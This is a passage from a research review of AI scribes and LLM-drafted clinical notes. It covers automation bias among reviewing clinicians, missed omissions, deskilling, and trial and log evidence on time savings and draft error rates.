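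The tool had summarised each note, combined those summaries into days, and then summarised the differences between the days. Small and colleagues attribute many of the errors in chronology to this repeated summarising. This qualifies the finding by Klang and colleagues that summarising each note first improves a discharge summary. One round of condensing may help the model find what matters, but information about when things happened can be lost in further rounds. Small and colleagues say that newer models can read more text at once and no longer need this workaround.

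A low edit rate could mean that the draft was good or that the editor left too many errors in. Both were probably true in this experiment. The AI drafts contained more of what a summary needs, but after three minutes of editing they had somewhat more false statements than the physicians' texts. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors.

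It doesn't measure the catch rate, however, because nobody counted the confabulations before the residents started editing. The attending physicians also gave comparative ratings instead of counting errors, and two raters chose exactly the same answer in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the question. At least one member of the team worked for Epic, the company that makes the tool.

### Why reviewers accept wrong text

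Automation bias is easiest to measure when each case has one right answer, as in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to show beside each image, and the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

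| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

These percentages don't carry over directly to visit notes. Competent people can differ on a BI-RADS category, so a radiologist may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion. But whether the woman with the painful knee takes methotrexate daily or weekly is a question of fact, and a doctor who stops to check will get it right. On the other hand, the radiologists had the image in front of them and one suggestion to assess, while a doctor with a draft note has dozens of statements to check, often without the recording. Sánchez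 adds that the experiment's error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

The word "automation" may also put too much of the blame on machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate under either label. This fits the New York experiment, in which the residents left more confabulations in the AI texts without being told which ones they were, though they may have guessed from the style. If the problem is that people tend to accept a ready-made answer, a banner that says "AI-generated, please check" will probably not help much.

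A large language model writes fabricated sentences in the same fluent, confident tone as the rest. Sánchez thinks this plausibly encourages automation bias, but notes that the studies in his review did not test it directly.

Research on speech recognition, an older technology, offers some indirect support for human review. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which shows that it can work very well under some conditions. The physicians in the portal study did far worse. One possible reason is that speech recognition errors often produce a phrase that makes no sense, such as a misheard drug name in an otherwise normal sentence, which readers notice, while a language model's mistakes usually make sense. But the two studies also differed in their reviewers, documents and definitions of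 an error, and these differences could also explain the gap.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

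Reviewers probably also miss more errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, since complacency tends to increase as a system becomes more reliable. In their study, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If only 1% of drafts in practice contain dangerous errors, a doctor may read for days without seeing one, and the catch rate could be even lower than one-third. Participants in a simulation may also suspect that the researchers are testing them and look harder for mistakes.

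### Memory and the time it takes to check

A reviewer who doubts a statement can rely on memory or check the source, but checking the source is slow. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, assume a typical adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, at which their median AI draft of 168 words takes about 42 seconds to read. In Nolan and Burke (2026), *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, transcripts of consultations lasting about 14 minutes averaged 2,226 words, which would take more than nine minutes to read at the same speed. A GP who sees 26 patients a day would need about four hours to read all the transcripts.

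Doctors don't spend that long. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto seeing patients played by members of the research team, with and without an AI scribe. With the scribe, the physicians took an average of 209 seconds from the end of the conversation to the finished note, compared with 155 seconds without it (p = 0.06). They scrolled for 40 seconds instead of 10. Of the 209 seconds, they spent about 99 typing, and the software took 29 to generate the note. That leaves around 80 seconds for reading the draft, scrolling and copying it into the record, although they could also read while they typed.

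Eighty seconds is long enough to read a note once or twice, but not to compare it with the transcript. Murray and colleagues did not count errors in the finished notes, so their simulation does not show how well reviewers caught them. In another simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

The New York residents had even less time relative to the task. The AI texts averaged 282 words, so one reading would take more than one of their three editing minutes. They had read the chart beforehand, but a resident who suspected an error had little time to find the right note and fix the text. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which automation bias grew as verification became more complicated. If that holds for documentation, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors in discharge summaries than in short replies, where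 the source fits on one screen.

Doctors who saw the patient can quickly check the note against their memory of the visit, an advantage that simulations with unfamiliar patients can't reproduce. A doctor who discussed methotrexate five minutes ago may notice at once that the note wrongly says "daily". This advantage shrinks by the evening, after twenty more patients, and disappears if the doctor's own understanding was wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used scripted Spanish-English consultations with 20 deliberate interpreter errors to test whether scribes would copy them into the note. The study didn't test reviewers, but a doctor who speaks no Spanish would remember the interpreter's version, so the faulty note would match the doctor's memory.

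Recording where reviewers look would be a better way to study checking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, which concerns chest X-rays, argues that ratings of trust or usefulness can't show whether people went back to the original evidence. Eye tracking could also show how often doctors open the transcript before signing, and which statements they check against it.

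### Why omissions escape review

The missing cough in the knee example left no trace in the draft. A reviewer can check a draft for hallucinations line by line, but omissions leave no fixed set of claims to verify. *OmitEHR* (2026), which describes software for finding omissions, gives this as the reason they are harder to detect. To find them, the reviewer has to go through the source, decide which details matter, and look for each one in the draft.

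The rest of the note can also make an omission harder to notice. In an article in The Hospitalist, an expert warns that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language. "No other symptoms," for example, reads as if someone asked the patient carefully, so a doctor who sees it has less reason to wonder about a cough than one who sees a blank space.

Clinicians miss many omissions even when they have the source and are looking for them. In a small experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read source texts alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without help from software, they found about half of the omissions. All three co-authored the paper, and they were working on benchmark texts with no patients waiting. A busy doctor checking a draft for general accuracy would probably find fewer.

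Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there, much as a doctor may assume that a tidy note covers everything. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample.

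In live use of an AI scribe at an emergency department in Melbourne, Akhlaghi and colleagues found that 76% of clinicians' changes were additions, and about 83% of those additions concerned something already in the transcript. This is good evidence that clinicians restore some of what the scribe leaves out when they review notes for sign-off. It doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the omissions that clinicians failed to restore.

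An omission missed in review can also become harder to discover later. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter that was not peer reviewed, describes what might happen if a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness. The next clinician wouldn't know that the patient had mentioned it. A referral letter or another AI summary based on the note would leave it out too, and by then only the patient would be likely to notice.

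### What clinicians may lose when they stop drafting

So far, this report has treated the draft as a product that a reviewer inspects. Many clinicians would object that writing a note is also part of working out what is wrong with the patient. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) make this argument about medical students and residents in *From authoring to editing*, though much of it applies to other doctors too.

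To write a note, a doctor has to decide which details matter, put them in order, and justify the plan. Doing so can reveal a problem. A doctor who has to write "probable flare of rheumatoid arthritis" in their own words may pause over why only one knee is swollen, or remember the cough. Reading a finished assessment demands much less. Raka and colleagues also point to the generation effect, the psychological finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. If that applies here, a doctor who doesn't write the note will remember less of the visit when checking the next draft.

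Raka and colleagues also point out that a note can be accurate in every detail and still misrepresent the doctor's thinking. For instance, a draft might list a minor complaint first and bury the symptom that led to the referral. A reviewer who checks facts one at a time would approve the draft.

The long-term worry is deskilling, or losing an ability through lack of practice. For students, Raka and colleagues worry more about "never-skilling", or never acquiring the ability at all. A doctor with twenty years of experience can probably tell when a draft's reasoning is off, but a student who has only ever edited drafts may not know what good reasoning in a note looks like.

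The best evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study covered 1,443 procedures, but it only compared three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also concerns spotting growths on a screen, a skill quite different from composing an assessment.

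Raka and colleagues say that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-generated notes or whether their reasoning suffers when they stop writing notes themselves. The experiment with New York residents comes closest, but it measured how much they edited, not what they learned or forgot.

The strength of the argument depends largely on when doctors do their thinking. They lose little by handing over the typing if they settle on a diagnosis while talking to the patient and the note merely records it, but if writing regularly changes their minds, they lose a safety check that nobody has ever measured. This probably varies by visit, since a repeat visit for a sore throat needs little reflection, while a patient with five conditions and twelve drugs may need a lot. Even before AI scribes, doctors who copied old notes forward or filled in templates weren't doing much reasoning on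 paper. A draft can also remind doctors of things they would have left out, which may be why the edited AI texts in New York were more complete.

Raka and colleagues propose keeping early training mostly free of AI drafts, followed by regular "AI-off" exercises and practice on notes with planted errors. In May 2026, they reviewed public materials from 25 leading US medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered ambient scribes. Nolan and Burke suggest a more radical change, in which clinicians write the notes and language models help review them. This would preserve the reasoning clinicians do when writing notes, and fatigue wouldn't affect the model's review of transcripts. However, clinicians would again have to do most of the typing that health systems bought scribes to eliminate.

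### How many errors remain after review

We can use the catch rates from these simulations to estimate what better prompts and better reviewing would each achieve. The formula introduced earlier also works for whole documents if the catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts are faulty (an invented number) and reviewers correct 30% of them, which is close to the physicians' rate in the portal study. Then 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 faulty documents remain after sign-off.

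| | Faulty drafts per 100 | Catch rate | Faulty documents after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Better prompt | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| Better review | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

A better prompt that halves the errors in drafts helps more here than raising the reviewers' catch rate to 50%. Reviewers would have to catch 65% of the faulty drafts to match it, about twice the share they catch at the start. The better prompt also takes no extra reviewer time, whereas a higher catch rate probably means slower reading.

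This assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the drafts improve. If reviewers relaxed and the rate fell from 30% to 10%, 4.5 faulty documents would remain instead of 3.5. Such a drop is a hypothesis. Biro and colleagues suggest complacency as a possible explanation for their results, but they gave every physician the same mix of good and faulty drafts, so they couldn't observe whether reviewers relax when fewer drafts are faulty.

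Even if reviewers relaxed so much that they caught nothing, 5 faulty documents would remain in this example, still fewer than the original 7. Relaxing is a greater danger when reviewers catch most errors to begin with. Reviewers who catch 80% of 10 faulty drafts leave 2. If a better prompt halves the faulty drafts but the reviewers then catch only 50%, they leave 2.5, so patients end up slightly worse off. When a prompt halves the faulty drafts, the outcome improves only if the new catch rate is above twice the old rate minus 100 percentage points. Reviewers who used to catch 80% would have to keep catching more than 60%, while those who used to catch less than half can't lose the entire gain.

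The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers read as carefully as before. Developers will find it easiest to fix the errors that clinicians notice and report, such as a garbled drug name. Suppose the better prompt removes five of the ten faulty drafts, including all three that reviewers would have caught. Reviewers miss the remaining five, which all go into the record, and the catch rate drops from 30% to zero.

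To tell these two effects apart, researchers would have to plant the same errors in sets of drafts with different overall error rates. One group of doctors could review four faulty drafts among 18, as in the portal study, and another could review the same four among 180. If the second group caught fewer, the likely reason would be that errors were rarer in their set. But at two minutes per draft, each doctor in that group would need six hours, and fatigue could also lower their catch rate, so the researchers would have to spread the work over several days.

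Such a trial should also include doctors who write without drafts. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a similar design for CT reports. Three readers worked both with simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors, and with standard templates prefilled with normal findings. An independent radiologist checked all the signed reports for clinically significant errors. A version of this study with far more readers, and with visit notes instead of scans, could show whether doctors given imperfect drafts sign better notes than doctors who work without drafts.

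## Trials and usage studies of time and workload

An AI draft saves a clinician time only if reading and correcting it takes less time than writing the document would have. Writing and correcting both take mental effort, which measures of time don't capture. The hospital also has to train staff and audit the notes. Most studies measure the total time clinicians spend on a document, so they can't show how much of it goes to checking the draft.

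### Editing drafts in a Kyoto eye department

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared editing AI drafts with writing the same documents directly. In February and March 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 21 physicians in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to one of the two tasks. Four withdrew for lack of time before learning their group, leaving eight editors and nine writers.

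Each physician wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six invented patients, whose conditions included cataract, glaucoma and retinal detachment. One group worked from drafts produced by CocktailAI, a tool that uses a small Google Gemini model to fill a template with facts from the patient's record. The other group used the same templates without the AI. Both groups could copy and paste from the record.

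The editors took 59 seconds less than the writers per summary (95% confidence interval, 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more) and 53 seconds more per referral (7 seconds less to 113 seconds more). Neither difference was statistically significant. The writers needed roughly seven and a half minutes for a summary and just under three for a referral. Each patient needed both documents, so the editors finished a patient's paperwork only six or seven seconds sooner.

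In another analysis, the team treated every document as independent, and both differences became significant. That analysis deserves less weight because documents written by the same person are not independent. Six summaries by one fast typist, for example, mostly reflect that person's typing speed.

Takayama and colleagues suspect that referrals took longer because they vary more in style, so physicians had to rework text from a rigid template. The order of the tasks may also have mattered. A physician who had just written the summary from scratch knew the case and could write the referral quickly, while one who had edited a summary may have had to look up details again.

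Eye specialists then scored each document's quality from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. They also scored the drafts as they stood before editing.

| | Discharge summaries | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Written by a physician | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Unedited draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Editing added 1.8 points to the summaries and 2.7 to the referrals, so the extra minute on referrals probably wasn't wasted. The edited referrals scored significantly higher than the ones physicians wrote alone (p = 0.004). The difference between edited and physician-written summaries could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

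These scores are promising, but the evidence is weak. Only one specialist rated each case, all the raters were co-authors, and the Kyoto department had helped develop CocktailAI. The raters also guessed the origin of many documents correctly, including 76% of the summaries that physicians wrote alone. A score out of 10 also doesn't measure how many errors the editors caught. The unedited drafts scored about as well as the physicians' own documents on possible harm, so the raters presumably marked the drafts down for other faults.

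### Two randomised trials of ambient scribes

Unlike the Kyoto study, which involved no real patients, the trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) took place in working clinics. Researchers led by Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, a Californian health system, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual without either scribe. The trial ran from November 2024 to early January 2025 and, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, covered 72,000 patient encounters.

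The table shows the change in each scribe group relative to usual care, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Wellbeing at work (Mini-Z, 10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
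| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time, but the two intervals overlap, so some of the difference between the products could be due to chance.

Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which lowers the average time saved. If all of Nabla's savings came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, those notes took about 32% less time (9.5 ÷ 29.5). There is little reason to expect the same reduction in the other visits, because physicians probably turned the scribe on when they expected it to help and left it off when the room was noisy or the note would be short.

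The physicians also rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, close to "occasionally". These ratings reflect only the errors that physicians noticed. In the portal simulation, most physicians missed each planted error, so the true frequency could be much higher.

UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes another randomised trial, with 66 physicians and advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners). The researchers randomly assigned them to three waves of 22, which started using the scribe at different times. In this stepped-wedge design, everyone eventually gets the tool, which helps with recruitment, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. That group shrinks with every wave, though, and the analysis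 has to separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed over those months.

Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians also reported less work exhaustion and felt less disengaged from other people, and note quality did not decline. A slight rise in professional fulfilment was not significant.

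Physicians in both trials necessarily knew whether they had a scribe. This matters little for time, which software records, but it could affect the survey answers. Physicians who hoped for a scribe may feel better for a while if they get one, or worse if they are assigned to the control group.

### What electronic records show about time

Electronic health records log how long users spend on each task, so researchers can study thousands of clinicians without timing them by hand. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues used these logs to compare 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, across five US academic health systems (*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, JAMA, April 2026).

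The team used a difference-in-differences method. They measured how much documentation time changed among clinicians with a scribe, then subtracted the change among clinicians without one. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as an update to the records software.

Clinicians with access spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction of about 10%. Their total time in the record fell by 13 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. For a doctor who sees 26 patients in those eight hours, 16 minutes comes to 37 seconds per patient.

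Clinicians who used the scribe more often saved more time. Those who used it in at least half of their visits spent 27 minutes less on documentation than clinicians without access. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of users used it that often. This figure may be slightly low, since the researchers had no usage data for a quarter of the users. Among users with data, the share was 43%.

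#### What the comparison can't exclude

At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to sign up. The method adjusts for lasting differences between clinicians, such as one always writing faster than another. Documentation time followed broadly similar trends in both groups before the scribes were introduced, which makes it less likely that the volunteers were already speeding up.

It can't rule out the effects of other changes that clinicians made around the time they got the scribe. For example, a doctor who signs up because paperwork has become unbearable may also decide to write shorter notes, and any time that saves would be wrongly attributed to the scribe.

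In the raw averages, documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians who got a scribe and rose by about seven minutes among those who didn't. The 16 minutes is therefore partly an estimate of how much longer documentation would have taken without the scribe. That estimate is too high if the clinicians without access spent longer on notes for reasons that didn't apply to scribe users. The raw averages, however, understate the time scribe users saved, because the "after" period began when the first clinician at each institution got access, while many others were still waiting.

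The figure for frequent users needs even more caution. Doctors may save more time by using a scribe more, but they also keep using a tool because it saves them time. A hospital that pushes reluctant doctors to use the scribe in half of their visits might therefore save less than 27 minutes.

ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out that the study didn't assess note quality. Some of the 16 minutes saved could therefore come from clinicians reviewing AI drafts less carefully than they used to write their own notes.

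Studies without a comparison group tend to report more favorable results. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review, describes 19 clinicians who used DAX in most of their visits and saved 1.8 minutes per visit compared with before. It also describes 3,442 physicians who used a digital scribe and whose time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter. Over the same period, time in notes fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among physicians in the same setting who didn't use the scribe. Adjusted for that decline, the saving was 12 seconds per encounter.

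### Less exhaustion without faster work

In the UCLA trial, physicians using DAX spent about as long on their notes as the control group, but reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. On all three measures of wellbeing, they did at least as well as physicians using the other scribe, which did save time.

A pilot at Stanford Health Care, published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026, found something similar for discharge summaries (Stanford University, 2026). According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's hospital course every night for ten weeks. It wrote a first version from the admission history and the latest note, revised it using the other notes in date order, and added citations to reduce hallucinations. Eleven physicians received the drafts by email and could use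 or ignore them. They used AI text for 57% of the 384 discharges.

The physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which wasn't statistically significant. But more than 65% thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore overestimate the return on its investment.

Even so, the average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers attribute this to "cognitive offloading", meaning that physicians need less effort to work from a draft's structure than to start with an empty page. This is plausible, because reading a chart and deciding what belongs in the summary is hard work at the end of a shift, even if it takes no longer than correcting a draft.

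The pilot can't confirm that explanation, because it had no control group and only ten physicians answered the survey. Two of them reported more burnout than before, and three reported a higher mental load. Physicians may well find it more tiring to look for errors in a fluent text than to write one.

The physicians also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. The researchers say that the omissions were identifiable during review, but this is known only for the ones the physicians reported. Nobody systematically compared each draft with the chart to find what the physicians had missed, so the 25% is a minimum.

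Many studies of visit notes also report large improvements in wellbeing. In the largest multi-site survey that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, said in the Mass General Brigham announcement that modest time savings are unlikely to account fully for such changes. Doctors may also enjoy the conversation more when they can look at the patient instead of typing. The surveys may overstate the improvement if people who volunteer for a new tool and like it are more likely to answer the follow-up. Better randomised trials could separate these explanations, particularly if they ran for a year rather than two months.

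Relief from mental effort is a benefit that hospitals may reasonably pay for even if doctors don't go home earlier. But it can conflict with safety. If using a draft is less tiring because the doctor no longer has to think through the whole visit, some of the relief may come from the same inattention that lets errors through. None of these studies measured both burnout and the share of errors that reviewers caught, so they can't show whether the least exhausted reviewers also miss the most errors.

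### Replies to patients

Portal replies are short, so drafting them with AI can save little writing time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies of drafts in live use. Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine, who used them for 20% of messages on average. The time they spent reading and writing didn't change, but their task load and exhaustion scores fell, as in the Stanford pilot.

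Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians who had AI-generated drafts with physicians who didn't, in a study of 10,679 replies. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time makes sense, since they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. Measuring reading and reply time separately is useful because a single total would have hidden that only reading time increased.

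#### Estimating edits from text

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated from text alone how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. No clinician edited the drafts, and the health system didn't use the models for live messages. Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, but the study didn't measure time. Of its 146,000 portal conversations, about 144,000 were used for training, and the team tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

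To make the estimate, the team took a reply that a clinician had written without seeing a draft. An LLM judge, a language model trained to compare texts, checked each sentence of the reply for matching content in the AI draft. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched content in the draft counted as text to delete. The team then combined the percentage of the reply that the draft already contained and the percentage of the draft worth keeping into one score, which stays low if either percentage is low.

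The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the draft text matched anything in their replies. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing compared with writing without a draft.

That interpretation is shaky, because using one clinician's reply as the draft for another's gave a score of only 0.24 in the same study. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message very differently, and a clinician who receives a sensible draft may send it even though they would have written something else. The method counts these differences as edits, so it probably overstates how much clinicians would change. But it ignores the time clinicians need to check statements that turn out to be correct. It also gives additions and deletions equal weight, although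 deleting a paragraph takes a second and thinking of the right question to add can take much longer.

One of Dartmouth's examples shows why thinking about a reply matters more than typing it. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft's failure to ask was typical. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. A busy physician who edited the diet advice and sent it would have saved time only by not asking about pregnancy.

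Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. He says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth says future work will measure how long clinicians spend editing.

### Work for the institution and for later readers

None of the time studies above deducts the hours that hospitals spend on training and auditing. As a rough estimate, a hospital with 100 clinicians who each save 16 minutes a day, 20 days a month, would save about 533 hours a month. If auditors compared five notes per clinician with their transcripts every month, at ten minutes a note, they would need about 83 hours, or 16% of the saving. A single hour of training for every clinician would take another 100 hours.

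Auditing a sample therefore looks affordable, but it is harder to justify if the real saving is 12 seconds a visit, or if each department wants its own template and has to test it separately. Labelling a decent sample of test drafts adds a few thousand pounds, although a supplier can spread that cost over many customers.

Some of the work may also move to later readers of the record, and a hospital that measures only the author's time would miss it. O'Kane and colleagues found that several studies with shorter writing times also reported longer notes. If a scribe saves its user one minute but adds 60 words to the note, each later reader needs about 15 seconds more to read it, so four readers would use up the whole saving.

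### The break-even point for checking

The time that a draft saves depends on how carefully the clinician checks it:

minutes saved = writing time avoided − time spent checking and correcting

Scribe users in the group of 3,442 physicians averaged 5.3 minutes on each note before they started using the scribe. Even if the draft removed all of that writing, a doctor with that average who spent 5.3 minutes reviewing the draft would save no time.

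Estimated review times vary across other studies. At a normal reading speed, the median draft in the Melbourne emergency department takes about 0.7 minutes to read once. In the simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The transcript of a 14-minute consultation takes about 9.4 minutes to read, so reading both the draft and the transcript takes about 10.1 minutes before the doctor corrects anything.

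| Review | Minutes per note | Result per note | Result over 26 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft once | 0.7 | 4.6 minutes saved | 2 hours saved |
| Edit it as in the simulation | 4.5 | 0.8 minutes saved | 21 minutes saved |
| Read the draft and the full transcript | 10.1 | 4.8 minutes lost | 2 hours 5 minutes lost |

With the same AI scribe and patients, a doctor who skims the notes gains two hours a day, while one who checks everything loses two hours. People who say scribes save time and people who say proper review makes them pointless could therefore both be right, because they are assuming different levels of review.

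The numbers come from different clinics and are not a forecast. Doctors still type part of the note themselves, so the gain from skimming would be smaller. A doctor who remembers the visit well can also check many statements without opening the transcript.

The example still helps to interpret the measured savings. If the clinicians in the five-system study had read a transcript for every visit with a scribe, their documentation time would almost certainly have risen. It fell, so most of them probably didn't read one every time. The main uncertainty is whether the logs capture time that clinicians spend reading in a scribe's own app. If they do, a large time saving is evidence that review was quick.

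Clinicians can spend longer checking a drafted discharge summary and still save time, because discharge summaries take longer to write. Stanford University puts the usual writing time at 15 to 30 minutes. The junior doctors at Imperial College Healthcare needed about ten minutes to evaluate a summary against the chart. If a draft removed all the writing, a doctor who spent ten minutes checking it would still save 5 to 20 minutes. The Stanford physicians saved only 2.9 minutes on average, perhaps because they ignored many of the drafts, or because they had to read the chart anyway to decide what should happen after discharge.

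A doctor could also check only the riskiest statements. It might take 15 seconds to find each of six items in the transcript, such as doses, allergies and follow-up dates. With one reading of the draft, the total would be 2.2 minutes, well below the break-even point. This check would catch the daily methotrexate in the knee example but miss the cough, because the doctor would have no reason to search for it.

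Better drafts make it harder to justify reading every transcript. Suppose that one draft in ten contains a major error that a quick reading misses, and that reading the transcript always reveals it. The doctor then spends about 94 minutes reading transcripts for each major error found. If a better prompt reduces the rate to one draft in 100, finding each error takes almost 16 hours.

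## Edit logs and clinicians' ratings from systems in use

Time logs show how long clinicians spend on a draft, but not what they change. To measure the changes, scribe companies can compare each draft with the signed note and count the words that differ. Some health systems also ask clinicians to rate the drafts. Both methods are cheap and use real patients' notes, so hospitals can apply them on a much larger scale than a simulation. But neither counts the errors that reviewers miss.

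### Physicians' ratings at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 visit notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each of them to rate 20 of their own drafts. Most rated fewer, and the team collected 356 ratings, covering 4.7% of the notes.

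The form covered omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions", which are things someone did say during the visit but that were misstated in the draft or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
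| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

As in the CREOLA experiments, omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more likely to be serious (22% scored 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions).

Nineteen drafts contained an error scored 4 or 5, so Taylor and colleagues describe the other 94.7% as free from significant errors. That percentage depends heavily on the cutoff they chose. One draft wrongly said that the patient was on methadone, and another said to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the plan. Both errors scored only 3. A draft that gave the patient a spouse's anxiety medication scored 2. All three errors could change treatment, so the doctors in the CREOLA experiments might well have called them major. If a score of 3 also counted as significant, between 6% and 17% of the drafts would have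 a significant error. The range is wide because the published table doesn't show how many drafts had errors of more than one type.

If the rated drafts were typical, even a 5.3% rate would mean the pilot produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months.

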